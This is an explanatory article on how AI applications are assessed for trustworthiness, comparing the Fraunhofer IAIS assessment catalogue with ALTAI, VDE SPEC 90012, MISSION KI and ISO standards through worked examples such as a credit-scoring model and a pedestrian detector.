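# Assessing the trustworthiness of an AI application: catalogues, metrics and assurance cases

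## What a trustworthiness assessment is

A trustworthiness assessment examines whether a particular AI application is good enough for a particular use in areas such as reliability, fairness, transparency and safety. For example, a bank might assess a credit-scoring system before deploying it, or a carmaker might assess the pedestrian detector in its next model. Both need a result that somebody else can check. Either the developer or an independent assessor may carry out the assessment. An independent assessor presents the findings in a report, a quality seal or a certificate.

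The assessor usually works from a catalogue, a document that lists what to examine and what evidence to ask for. Metrics turn data about the system into numbers. An assurance case is an argument, based on those numbers and the other evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Why a learned system is hard to test

Programmers write conventional software to a specification, which states what the program should do with each kind of input. Testers compare the program's outputs with the specification and report any differences as bugs, which programmers can find in the code and fix. Large programs can also be divided into small units, so testers can check each unit and use the results to judge the whole. Poretschkin points out in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* that a neural network usually cannot be divided in this way. Testers have to test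 it as a whole, often over a practically unlimited range of inputs.

A learned system also lacks a specification. Its developers start from examples, and nobody has written down the right output for most of the inputs it will meet. Testers call this the oracle problem, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists it among the reasons why traditional testing falls short. People can sometimes supply the answer afterwards, for example by looking at the photograph that the system classified, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that machine-learning systems break the assumption of deterministic behaviour. This is true of generative models that sample their outputs, but many classifiers return the same answer to the same image every time.

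What a failed test means changes as well. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, works through an image classifier that tells dogs from cats. One cat labelled as a dog does not point to a faulty line of code, and it does not show that the system is defective, because everyone expects some errors. Only the error rate counts, and the rate depends on the test set. Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the supplier has promised 90% overall. If *c* is the share of cats among the test images, the expected accuracy is

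0.95*c* + 0.85(1 − *c*).

A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs will report about 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs will report about 86%. The first will pass the system and the second will fail it, although both calculated correctly. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, which gives a figure of 90.7%, so the promise narrowly holds there.

Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must occur in the same proportions as in the intended use. This is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a rare input can cause most of the harm. For example, a test set that matches ordinary traffic will contain very few children stepping out between parked cars at dusk. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the assessment catalogue of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, therefore describes tests on the inputs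 that developers expect in operation as well as tests designed to find a model's weak points.

Assessment results can also become outdated. Some models keep learning in use, and even a model that has stopped learning can start to fail when its inputs change.

### From principles to checks

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body, in June 2018. The group presented its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a public consultation on a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) gives the seven requirements that an AI system should meet:

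- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system
- technical robustness and safety: the system withstands errors and attacks, with a fallback for when it fails
- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and looks after the quality of all its data
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation of its decisions
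- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it
- societal and environmental well-being: its makers consider the effects on society and nature, including for later generations
- accountability: somebody answers for the results, and people whom the system harms can seek redress

These headings have lasted. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) treats the guidelines as the basis of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. However, the guidelines give testers almost no specific instructions. For example, they include accuracy, reliability and reproducibility under robustness, but don't specify how accurate a given system has to be, or on which inputs.

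The High-Level Expert Group on AI next produced a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), after a pilot phase that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. It breaks each requirement into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. One question under accuracy is whether the organisation has put steps in place to monitor and document the system's accuracy. A team can truthfully answer yes even if the accuracy it documents is poor. Under fairness, the organisation should say whether it considered other definitions before choosing its own, whether it consulted the affected communities about the right one, and whether it has metrics to test the definition it chose. ALTAI leaves the organisation to decide which definition suits which use.

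This design is reasonable for the group's purpose. The group wanted to prompt reflection, invited organisations to pick the questions relevant to them, and expressly declined to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI complies with the seven requirements. An outside assessor who has to reach a verdict needs more than ALTAI provides.

Fraunhofer IAIS wrote its catalogue to fill this gap. *AI Assessment Catalog*, the institute's page about the work, describes the existing guidelines as "quite abstract", with hardly any concrete requirements for companies and developers. The institute published the catalogue in German in July 2021 and in English translation in January 2023, for developers, assessors and auditors.

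The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues gives a procedure for deriving requirements from the application at hand, and the people who use it must set the values and defend them. To explain why they did not write a table of pass marks, Poretschkin and colleagues use an example from the German standardisation roadmap for AI. The BLEU score rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its closeness to a human translation. The roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters, so a single pass mark would be too strict for the posts or too lax for the letters. Setting a pass mark is even harder for fairness, which has many competing metrics, than for translation, which has a familiar one.

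### The vocabulary, on a small example

For example, a handwriting reader on a tablet suggests how to complete a word as the user writes it with a stylus. Its core is a machine-learning model, such as a neural network that takes an image of the strokes and returns a probability for each letter. Other code straightens and rescales the image beforehand and picks the most likely letters afterwards. The model and this code together form the *AI component*. The *embedding* is the conventional software and hardware around it: the touch screen, the window that displays the suggestion, and perhaps a monitor that discards scribbles.

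An assessor judges the *AI application*, which is the whole input-to-output function in its context of use. The surrounding system can spoil a good model's results, while a mediocre model may work well if a monitor catches its worst errors. The requirements also depend on the context. Poretschkin and colleagues compare a reading application that suggests words with one that verifies signatures on contracts. A wrong suggestion delays the user by a second, but a mistake about a signature could let a forgery through, so the signature checker has to meet stricter requirements.

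A *dimension* is a top-level aspect of trustworthiness, such as reliability or fairness; the Fraunhofer catalogue has six. Each dimension contains *risk areas*, which group related risks that similar precautions can reduce. For example, errors on ordinary handwriting and errors on handwriting shaken by a moving train belong to different risk areas of reliability.

Each risk area needs a stated objective, for instance that the reader seldom suggests a wrong word to its intended users. A *criterion* is a checkable condition that shows whether the objective has been met. It can be qualitative, such as "the user can dismiss any suggestion with one tap". A quantitative criterion needs a *metric*, which is a defined calculation that yields a number, and a *target interval*, which is the range of values acceptable for this application. Here the metric might be the share of suggestions that are correct,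 and the target interval might be 95% to 100%.

A *measure* is a step that reduces a risk or tests for it, such as collecting training samples from left-handed writers or running the finished reader on fresh samples. The word never means a number in this vocabulary. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the measures. The handwriting reader's residual risk includes the wrong suggestions that the target interval still allows, up to one in twenty, and the chance that a hurried user accepts one of them.

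### Down from risks, up from evidence

Poretschkin and colleagues divide the assessment into two phases. In the top-down phase, the assessor turns risks into criteria. The assessor first rates how much harm a failure in each dimension could do in this application, and sets aside any dimension rated "low". Fairness, for example, may be set aside for a system that inspects machine parts, uses no personal data and has no significant effect on people. For the remaining dimensions, the assessor goes through the risk areas, identifies the risks the application faces, and writes objectives that state when the residual risk would be acceptable. The assessor then derives the criteria from these objectives and gives a reason for every metric and target interval.

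The bottom-up phase starts with the developer documenting measures under four headings: data, AI component, embedding and operation. Depending on the type of measure, the developer provides a written account of a design decision, a test report, a description of a process that staff will follow once the system runs, or some combination of these. The assessor uses this material to judge first whether the criteria in each risk area are met, then each dimension, and finally the application as a whole, across all dimensions. The assessor records an unmet criterion as a discrepancy and weighs it at the next level, so it does not automatically fail the application. A limited gap may be tolerable there if it comes from an unavoidable conflict between two dimensions.

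Fixing the criteria first matters because a developer who has already seen a result of 93% can usually find a reason why 90% was the right target. But developers can use the catalogue to prepare the whole file themselves, and the finished file looks the same whichever part they wrote first, so it doesn't prove that they fixed the criteria first. The catalogue also provides for assessors who run their own tests, which gives the assessment a higher level of assurance. These tests guard against flattering evidence, but they do little about a target chosen after the developer saw the results.

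Engineers in other fields call the argument that comes out of the bottom-up phase an *assurance case*. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines it as an auditable argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence and made for a given context. For the tablet, the claim might be that the reader is accurate enough to suggest words to adult customers, and the evidence might be a test report with 96% correct suggestions. The argument connects the evidence to the claim by reasoning that the people in the test write like the customers, that the test words resemble what customers write, and that 96% lies within a justified target interval. If the people in the test were all calligraphy students, the report would do little to support the claim. An assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe is called a *safety case*. *Clear,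 Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and repeats the field's warning against "paper safety", a case that merely rubber-stamps a system.

Practical experience with the Fraunhofer procedure is encouraging, though limited. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied it to a system that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an art installation, and assessed only reliability and fairness. Their first pass showed that the data contained too little information on race and age to assess fairness. They adapted the data sets, improved the model and judged that it then met the criteria in both dimensions. Because they had built the system themselves, the exercise is better evidence that the catalogue helps developers find faults than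 that its verdicts are sound. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) reports that the catalogue organises an assessment well but that the process is documentation-heavy.

### Products, organisations and models

The Fraunhofer catalogue is mainly for assessing products. A buyer who asks whether an AI product is trustworthy may instead receive a certificate for the company's management system or a benchmark score, but each of these measures something other than the product's trustworthiness.

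The best-known standard for AI management is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An auditor who applies it examines the organisation's policies, responsibilities, and methods for assessing risks and correcting mistakes. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard has thirty-eight controls under nine objectives, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits in between. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* presents it as a way to manage AI across an organisation rather than examine the details of specific applications. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, says more directly that conformity with the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. The maker of the handwriting reader could hold a valid certificate and still sell a reader that fails left-handed users.

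Audits of this kind rest on the assumption, as Poretschkin puts it, that good processes also lead to good AI applications. This is plausible but sometimes false. Product assessors must also consider processes, because an application may deteriorate after the test and somebody has to notice. The Fraunhofer catalogue therefore includes organisational requirements for the period of operation, although the main question is whether the planned processes would suffice for the one application being assessed.

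A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Audit Cards* (2025) counts benchmarks among the evaluations that an auditor may run on a model, and separates the audit of a model from the audit of an application or of an organisation's governance. A benchmark score usually describes the model without its embedding and on a different mix of inputs from the application's, and the score depends on that mix, as in the example of the dogs and cats. A handwriting recognition model that scores 98% on a public collection of neat English words may do far worse on doctors' notes. The score also comes without a target interval, so 98% may be more than enough for suggesting words and far too low for verifying signatures. A benchmark score can still serve as evidence in an assurance case if the argument shows that the benchmark's inputs resemble those the application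 will meet.

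## How the main catalogues divide trustworthiness into risk areas and criteria

The Fraunhofer catalogue has six dimensions, which Poretschkin and colleagues adapted from the seven requirements of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The dimensions contain 19 risk areas in total, with two to five in each. The letters in brackets are the catalogue's own abbreviations.

| Dimension | Risk area | What can go wrong |
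|---|---|---|
| Fairness (FN) | Fairness (FN) | The application learns to treat people unfairly during development |
| | Control of dynamics (CD) | It becomes unfair later, as conditions or users' behaviour change |
| Autonomy and control (AC) | Task distribution between humans and AI application (TD) | The application has too much autonomy, or its users have too little |
| | Information and empowerment (IE) | Users and affected people know too little about the application and its risks |
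| Transparency (TR) | Transparency for users and affected persons (UA) | They cannot get an adequate explanation of a decision |
| | Transparency for experts (EX) | Experts cannot follow how the application behaves |
| | Auditability (AU) | The records of development and operation are too thin to check |
| | Control of dynamics (CD) | The need for explanation changes, or the explanation methods do |
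| Reliability (RE) | Reliability in standard cases (SC) | The AI component makes errors on regular inputs |
| | Robustness (RO) | It makes errors on disturbed or manipulated inputs that it should still handle |
| | Intercepting errors at model level (IM) | Inputs that it cannot be expected to handle go unnoticed |
| | Uncertainty estimation (UE) | Its estimate of its own uncertainty is missing, unrealistic or unusable |
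| | Control of dynamics (CD) | Its performance declines as the model or its surroundings change |
| Safety and security (S) | Functional safety (FS) | A malfunction causes injury or damage because the embedding is badly designed |
| | Integrity and availability (IA) | Falsified data changes the application's behaviour or puts it out of action |
| | Control of dynamics (CD) | New threats appear, or old safeguards lose their effect |
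| Data protection (DP) | Protection of personal data (PD) | The application uses personal data unlawfully, or somebody can re-identify people |
| | Protection of business-relevant information (BI) | The application gives away trade secrets |
| | Control of dynamics (CD) | New background information makes people identifiable, or the rules change |

The catalogue groups risks by the measures that reduce them, so the same accident can appear in several areas. For example, a pedestrian detector may miss somebody because of light rain or because of fog too thick for any camera. Rain belongs under robustness because the developer can train the model on rainy images. Training does not help against such thick fog, so the system has to detect when its images are unusable, and this risk belongs under intercepting errors at model level.

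The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues covers only risks that machine learning creates or increases. It leaves out code quality and hardware security. It also leaves out the case in which a car recognises a pedestrian correctly but cannot brake in time, so a carmaker also has to apply the usual vehicle safety standards. The catalogue has no separate dimension for environmental effects, although the High-Level Expert Group listed them.

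### Control of dynamics, and how to read an identifier

"Control of dynamics", which appears in every dimension except autonomy and control, deals with assessment results that become outdated. One cause is *model drift*, in which the model keeps learning and picks up something bad from new data. The other is *concept drift*, in which the world around the model changes. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a new law under which insurance premiums may no longer depend on gender. A pricing model that was acceptable before the law becomes unfair even though the model itself hasn't changed.

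Every step in the catalogue has an identifier, so that one part of the file can refer to another. FN-R-CD-CR-01 breaks down as follows:

- FN is the fairness dimension
- R shows that the entry belongs to a risk area
- CD is the risk area, control of dynamics
- CR marks a criterion (RI would mark the risk analysis, ME a measure and OA the overall assessment)
- 01 is its number

Under this criterion, the developer has to choose a suitable frequency for checking whether the application's outputs are still fair, and justify that choice. The checks use the metric and target interval that the developer chose for the original assessment under another criterion, FN-R-FN-CR-01.

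Suppose a bank has decided to compare approval rates between age groups, and about 30 people under 25 apply for credit each month. One decision changes that group's monthly approval rate by more than three percentage points, so a monthly check would raise many false alarms. A quarterly check covers about 90 applicants, and one decision changes the rate by about one point. The bank could give this as its reason for checking quarterly, but an assessor might still object that three months is a long time to leave unfair rejections undiscovered.

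The criterion only sets how often to check. The checking itself is a measure, FN-R-CD-ME-02. Further measures cover training data collected during operation, correcting unfair behaviour, and monitoring outside changes such as new laws.

### Where measures apply and what proves them

The catalogue groups measures into four categories, and robustness has measures in each. For a pedestrian detector, the developer justifies the choice of disturbed test images (data), trains the model to cope with disturbances (AI component), tests the detector once it is installed with its real camera (embedding), and monitors inputs and outputs on the road (operation). In an example from Poretschkin and colleagues, a doubtful estimate of 35 km/h for a pedestrian's speed triggers a check by a second unit.

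The catalogue does not propose every type of measure for every risk area. It proposes none in the AI component or the embedding for keeping an application fair over time, so that area depends entirely on new training data and on what staff do during operation.

Each measure also carries a code for the proof that the developer has to supply:

- "Do" stands for documentation, which must let a competent outsider understand why the measure works
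- "Te" stands for a test report, which has to describe the test data and the set-up as well as the results
- "Pr" stands for a process, which the developer describes step by step even if the application is not yet running

A measure may need more than one kind. FN-R-CD-ME-02 needs all three, while the criterion FN-R-CD-CR-01 needs only documentation.

Process descriptions allow an application to pass an assessment before anyone uses it. They are the weakest of the three proofs, because a bank can describe a quarterly check and never carry it out. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore recommend that an assessment during operation also examine whether the processes exist in practice and work.

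### Five other frameworks

Several other frameworks cover similar ground, but they have different purposes.

| Framework | Published by | Purpose | Main headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 | VDE, a German technology association; version 1.0, April 2022 | Describing how far an AI product meets certain values, for instance on a label | Transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, reliability |
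| MISSION KI standard | MISSION KI, a German federal initiative; November 2025 | Voluntary assessment of AI systems below the EU's high-risk threshold | Reliability; AI-specific cybersecurity; data quality, protection and management; non-discrimination; transparency; human supervision and control |
| AIC4 | BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security; February 2021 | Auditing AI services in the cloud | Robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability, bias |
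| ISO/IEC 25059 | The standards bodies ISO and IEC; first edition, June 2023 | Common terms for specifying and measuring the quality of AI systems | Software quality characteristics such as reliability, security and maintainability |
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) | NIST, the US standards institute; 2023 | Managing an organisation's AI risks | Reliability; safety; security and resiliency; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness |

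AIC4 extends C5, the BSI's criteria catalogue for cloud computing, so it mainly suits cloud service providers. Poretschkin and colleagues object that it neither specifies the requirements for its AI-specific risks nor explains how to judge whether a particular system meets them. Meyer-Vitali's *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* (2025) still names it as an important source, alongside the Fraunhofer catalogue.

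ISO/IEC 25059 adapts an established family of software quality standards to AI and breaks broad characteristics into narrower ones. In the overview by arc42, a website on software architecture, robustness comes under reliability, while "intervenability", an operator's ability to step in before harm occurs, comes under security. According to ISO (2023), users can compare their own requirements with the standard to see whether any are missing. It is therefore a good checklist for a team that has already drafted its criteria, but it does not supply target values. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 25058, adds quality measures and guidance, and ISO is revising it too.

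The current edition of ISO/IEC 25059 was published in 2023, and a second is in preparation. The draft listed by DIN, the German standards body, refers to "quality models" in its title, where the first edition had a single model, and it covers AI services as well as systems. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* records that the enquiry on the European version closed on 12 March 2026 and gives July 2027 as the publication date. A team that organises a long-lived file under the 2023 headings may have to rearrange it.

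The AI RMF applies at the level of the organisation. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) summarises its four activities as identifying risks (map), analysing and tracking them (measure), prioritising and acting on them (manage), and maintaining a culture of risk management (govern). *Evaluation methods and frameworks* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2024) classes the AI RMF as a related framework for managing risk, separate from the seven evaluation frameworks it compares. A bank could use the AI RMF to organise the work on all its models, but would still need criteria for assessing its credit-scoring model.

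### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

VDE SPEC 90012 has a different structure from the Fraunhofer catalogue. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, took it from a 2020 report by the AI Ethics Impact Group. The abbreviation VCIO stands for its four levels, which one branch of the specification illustrates:

1. The *value* is a general concern, here reliability.
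2. The *criterion* says what fulfils the value, here robustness and reliability by design.
3. The *indicator* is a question that helps to judge the criterion, here whether the developer ensured the quality of the system's development.
4. The *observable* is what the assessor finds, on a scale from A (best) to G (worst).

For this indicator, an A requires live tests that cover the intended operating conditions and other situations the developer could reasonably foresee. Live tests in the intended conditions alone receive a B, and virtual tests receive at most a C. All three grades also require the developer to justify the models, metrics and testing strategy.

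The Fraunhofer catalogue uses "criterion" for a checkable condition, whereas VDE SPEC uses it for a broad heading, closer to a Fraunhofer risk area. In VDE SPEC, assessors check the observables. The specification has 15 criteria under its five values. Some have no counterpart among the Fraunhofer risk areas, such as working conditions in the supply chain and ecological sustainability, which both fall under fairness.

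Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote the Impact Group's warning that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. People who accept the value "fairness" can still disagree about its criteria, indicators and observables. For example, one person may think that fairness concerns only the people whom the system judges, while another includes workers in the supply chain, such as those who labelled the training data. The consortium behind VDE SPEC therefore had to decide the question itself.

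The lower levels also involve decisions, even where they look technical. Ranking live tests above virtual ones is a judgement about evidence that a carmaker could dispute, since a simulator, unlike a test track, can put a child in front of the car ten thousand times. The line between a B and a C also reflects how much effort the consortium thought it fair to demand. The Impact Group concludes that each level needs a fresh value judgement, informed by science and technical knowledge. A good grade therefore means that the product did well by the consortium's idea of reliability, which a buyer may not share.

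The Fraunhofer procedure needs such judgements too, but leaves more of them to the assessors of each application. VDE SPEC describes every product on the same scale, whatever risk it poses, and sets no minimum level. Buyers can compare two products, but they or a public authority must decide which grade is good enough. A Fraunhofer assessment is meant to settle what is good enough for one application, using target intervals chosen for it, so its results are harder to compare across products. A bank that has to convince an auditor needs a Fraunhofer assessment, while a retailer choosing between two chatbots may be better off with VDE SPEC grades.

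The MISSION KI standard combines the two approaches. Its main sources were VDE SPEC 90012, the Fraunhofer catalogue and AIC4, according to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's collection of tools for trustworthy AI. The standard uses the four VCIO levels, with a shorter scale from A to D. Like a Fraunhofer assessment, it begins by rating how much protection the application needs, and the required grade depends on that rating. The assessment checks whether the measures plausibly suit the application's needs, but does not quantify the residual risk. The bank is outside the standard's intended audience because the EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

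### One missed pedestrian in three catalogues

Suppose a few stickers on a jacket make a detector miss the person wearing it, although people looking at the camera image see an ordinary pedestrian. Engineers call such an input, in which a small change causes a large error, an *adversarial example*. The stickers may be there by chance, or somebody may have designed them to fool the detector. The catalogues classify this fault, ordinary bad weather and the safe reaction that should follow a failure as follows.

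| Event | Fraunhofer catalogue | VDE SPEC 90012 | MISSION KI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or dirt alters the image | Reliability (robustness) | Reliability (indicator R1.4) | Reliability (performance and robustness) |
| Somebody alters the image on purpose | Reliability (robustness); also safety and security (integrity and availability) | Reliability (indicator R1.6) | AI-specific cybersecurity |
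| The system switches to a safe state | Safety and security (functional safety) | Reliability (indicator R2.2) | Reliability (fallback plans and general safety) |

Poretschkin and colleagues put adversarial examples under reliability because they are caused by a weakness in the model that matters even when nobody is attacking. The developer estimates how frequent and how strong such disturbances will be, sets a target interval for the detector's performance on them, and trains and tests the model accordingly.

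The same fault is handled differently under integrity and availability, where the developer estimates the likelihood of an attack and the damage to expect over the application's lifetime. The measures leave the AI component itself unchanged. They include encrypting the training data and the model's weights, since attackers who know the model well usually succeed more often.

The two treatments also need different numbers. Rain does not pick the image that the detector handles worst, but an attacker does. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of randomly chosen sticker patterns. That may be tolerable if the patterns occur by chance. An attacker who can try 300 independent patterns on the detector, however, will find at least one that works with a probability of

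1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A reliability test that reports only the 1% therefore gives little information about an attack. Query limits, which the catalogue lists under integrity and availability, would slow this attacker only if the attacker has no copy of the detector to practise on. Conversely, a team that treats the fault purely as a security problem may restrict access to the model but leave the weakness in place, so an ordinary patterned coat can still trigger it.

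VDE SPEC has no separate value for security, so both causes count towards the grade for reliability. The grades for resistance to attacks (R1.6) depend on how fully the maker has defined its protective measures and how openly it documents them. They do not include a tolerable rate of missed pedestrians, so a carmaker could document its defences perfectly and still have a detector that the stickers fool.

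Under the MISSION KI standard, the assessor has to distinguish accidentally altered images from deliberately altered ones, although the two may be identical. This choice can decide whether anyone tests for the fault. According to the OECD, assessors always examine reliability, but under defined conditions they can set the other values aside in whole or in part. A museum that uses the detector to count visitors might rule out cybersecurity in this way, and then nobody would have to test it with deliberately altered images. The Fraunhofer catalogue avoids this gap because it places adversarial examples under reliability, which can never have a low protection requirement.

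### Too long, or not detailed enough

Brajovic and colleagues consider the Fraunhofer catalogue the most comprehensive guideline they know of, but find that its length, about 160 pages, can make it "cumbersome". They also criticise it for spreading data requirements across several risk areas. A bank's data team, for example, has to look under fairness for balanced training data, under reliability for correct labels, under data protection for the lawful use of personal records, and under safety and security for protection against tampering.

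Their alternative is a set of four cards that follow the order of development: use case, data, model and operation. They interviewed certification experts and tried the cards on three use cases. The cards also add questions, such as why a solution without AI would not be enough and what has gone wrong in similar systems. Developers will probably find this order easier. But an assessor who wants to judge fairness has to collect evidence from several cards, while the Fraunhofer arrangement already groups that evidence together.

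*A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) keeps the six dimensions and removes some of the repetition. It covers data first, and covers control of dynamics and auditability once for the whole application. This saves space, but asking about future changes only once makes it easier to overlook a change that affects only fairness, such as the new insurance law.

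The catalogue partly addresses the complaint about size with rules that shorten the file a team has to write. Assessors can skip a dimension with a low protection requirement, developers need not take every measure listed, and teams can cite a document written for one risk area in another. The criticism of the arrangement still holds, because these rules do not help the data team find its requirements.

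The MISSION KI standard, which Fraunhofer IAIS helped to write, is more practical for smaller companies. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) presents it as an aid for start-ups and smaller firms, which have few staff and little money, and an online portal guides them through the assessment. The standard does not help the makers of high-risk systems, who have the most to document.

Other critics find too little detail in the frameworks. Scher and colleagues compared seven, including the Fraunhofer catalogue, VDE SPEC and ALTAI, and concluded that not all of them give an auditor enough to assess every dimension properly. They do not rank the frameworks or say which dimensions each one covers too thinly, so their finding is of limited help in choosing one.

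Poretschkin and colleagues had made a similar criticism of the Impact Group's original framework, which in their view informed end users but lacked a closer analysis from a computer science perspective. VDE SPEC, published after that criticism, partly addresses it. Its indicators cover test strategies, changing environments and fail-safe behaviour, and it takes its definition of an AI application from the Fraunhofer catalogue. It does not specify which metric suits a particular detector or what value that metric should reach.

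Scher and colleagues are cautious about their comparison because they think only applying the frameworks to many different AI systems will show whether the technical details are sufficient, too vague or excessive. Two of them, Waxnegger and Kowald, later took part in the Fraunhofer assessment of the emotion recogniser, which left out most of the catalogue's 19 risk areas.

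## Defining the system and deciding how closely to examine it

An assessment starts with a short description of the application, which Poretschkin and colleagues call the *AI profile*. It gives an outside assessor an overview before the detailed work begins. The profiles of two invented applications, a bank's credit-scoring system and a carmaker's pedestrian detector, might look like this:

| | Credit-scoring system | Pedestrian detector |
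|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide on about 600 applications a month for consumer loans of up to €10,000 | Find pedestrians ahead of a car that drives itself in cities at up to 50 km/h |
| Inputs | Application form, account history, credit bureau record | Images from a front camera |
| Outputs | Probability of default, then "approve", "refuse" or "refer to a loan officer" | Position of each pedestrian, with a confidence value |
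| Excluded uses | Mortgages, business loans, setting interest rates | Motorways, country roads, snow, thick fog |
| Human role | Loan officers decide referred cases and can overturn a refusal | The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road, but takes over after a warning |
| Architecture | A decision-tree model; fixed rules turn its probability into a decision | A neural network; other software checks its results against earlier images |
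| Learning in operation | None; the bank retrains the model once a year | None; the carmaker installs new versions as updates |

The excluded uses matter because a bank with a working score will be tempted to use it for mortgages too, which the assessment would not cover. The MISSION KI standard also begins with a description of the use case. According to the OECD, the standard's results apply only to the version assessed and lapse if the intended purpose changes.

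### Where the application ends

A pedestrian detector is one part of a car, so the assessor has to know which other parts to include. Poretschkin and colleagues decide this by function. In their example, the application includes the software that checks the consistency of the detector's output, but not the route-planning software. The consistency check can change which pedestrians the application reports, while the route planner only uses the report.

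By the same reasoning, the bank's fixed rules belong to the credit-scoring application. The model produces only a probability of default, and a probability of 7% refuses nobody until a rule turns it into a decision. The software that pays out the loan lies outside. (The catalogue assumes one AI component per application, so systems with several need extra work.)

Parts outside the boundary still affect the result, so the developer should write down what the application assumes about them. For example, the detector's developers might assume that the car reacts within half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² on a wet road. Under these assumptions, the car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

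### Which inputs the application should handle

The *application domain* is the set of inputs that the application will receive in use and should process correctly. The developer describes it in detail, gives examples, and distinguishes it from similar domains that the application is not meant for. The bank's domain might be complete loan applications from adults with at least a year of credit records. A loan application from a recent immigrant without such a record falls outside this domain, so the system should refer it to a loan officer.

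The developer also sets the *application boundary*, which is the level of disturbance up to which the AI component should still work. To set it, the developer must estimate how often each disturbance will occur, how strong it will be and what damage an error could cause. For the detector, the boundary might be a certain intensity of rain.

A related concept, the *operational design domain*, comes from automated driving, where it means the conditions under which the system should operate safely, such as the weather, the place and the time of day (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since adapted it to machine-learning components in aircraft.

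An operational design domain usually describes the world around the vehicle, while an application domain describes the inputs. Dario and colleagues point out that the boundaries of the two do not always align. Suppose the carmaker wants the car to handle pedestrians up to 40 metres away. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person *h* metres tall at a distance of *d* metres appears about

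1,000 × *h* / *d* pixels tall.

At 40 metres, a 1.7-metre adult is about 43 pixels tall in the image and a 1-metre child is about 25. If the developer defines the application domain as people at least 40 pixels tall, the adult is included at that distance, but the child is not included until 25 metres. The car needs 23 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.14 seconds to spare. Each definition looks reasonable by itself, and the problem shows up only when somebody converts one into the other.

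*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) contrasts the scenarios that developers of self-driving cars use with its own approach for aircraft, which starts from categories of data. The detector needs both, because a scenario such as a child stepping out between parked cars shows what matters on the road, while the data categories show what the network has to recognise.

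A list of permitted ranges is not enough to define a system's operating conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) distinguishes parameters and their ranges from the relations between them. For example, a list that permits speeds up to 50 km/h and moderate rain also permits 50 km/h in moderate rain, even if the carmaker never tested above 30 km/h in the rain. Experts can often state the ranges, but they can hardly work out all the relations in advance when these depend on something as complex as the weather.

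Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition *i* gives a new condition *x* an affinity αᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The combined affinity is

α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*)),

and *x* belongs to the domain if α(*x*) reaches a set threshold. With two records and affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They tested the method on synthetic data and on a case from aviation. It can reveal combinations that experts forgot, but it cannot settle where the system ought to work. A fleet that has driven only in summer produces a domain without winter, and somebody still has to decide whether the car may drive in January.

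### How much harm a failure could do

The developer next rates each dimension as low, medium or high in a *protection requirements analysis*. Poretschkin and colleagues took this step from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for basic IT security. The rating reflects only the possible harm, not its likelihood, so good test results do not lower it. Each dimension has its own scale:

| Dimension | Harm that counts | Example rated low | Example rated high |
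|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Interference with people's personal rights | Predicting machine failures | Granting visas |
| Autonomy and control | Limits on people's ability to judge a situation or to act | Identifying bird calls | Altering a carer's voice so that patients with dementia think they hear a relative |
| Transparency | Unsafe use, extra cost or a breach of the law because people cannot follow the outputs | Face recognition at a door | A medical diagnosis that nobody can trace |
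| Reliability | The worst damage from a wrong output that no human corrects | None possible | Recommending medical treatment |
| Safety and security | Injury, property damage or financial loss | Composing music | Detecting people for a self-driving car |
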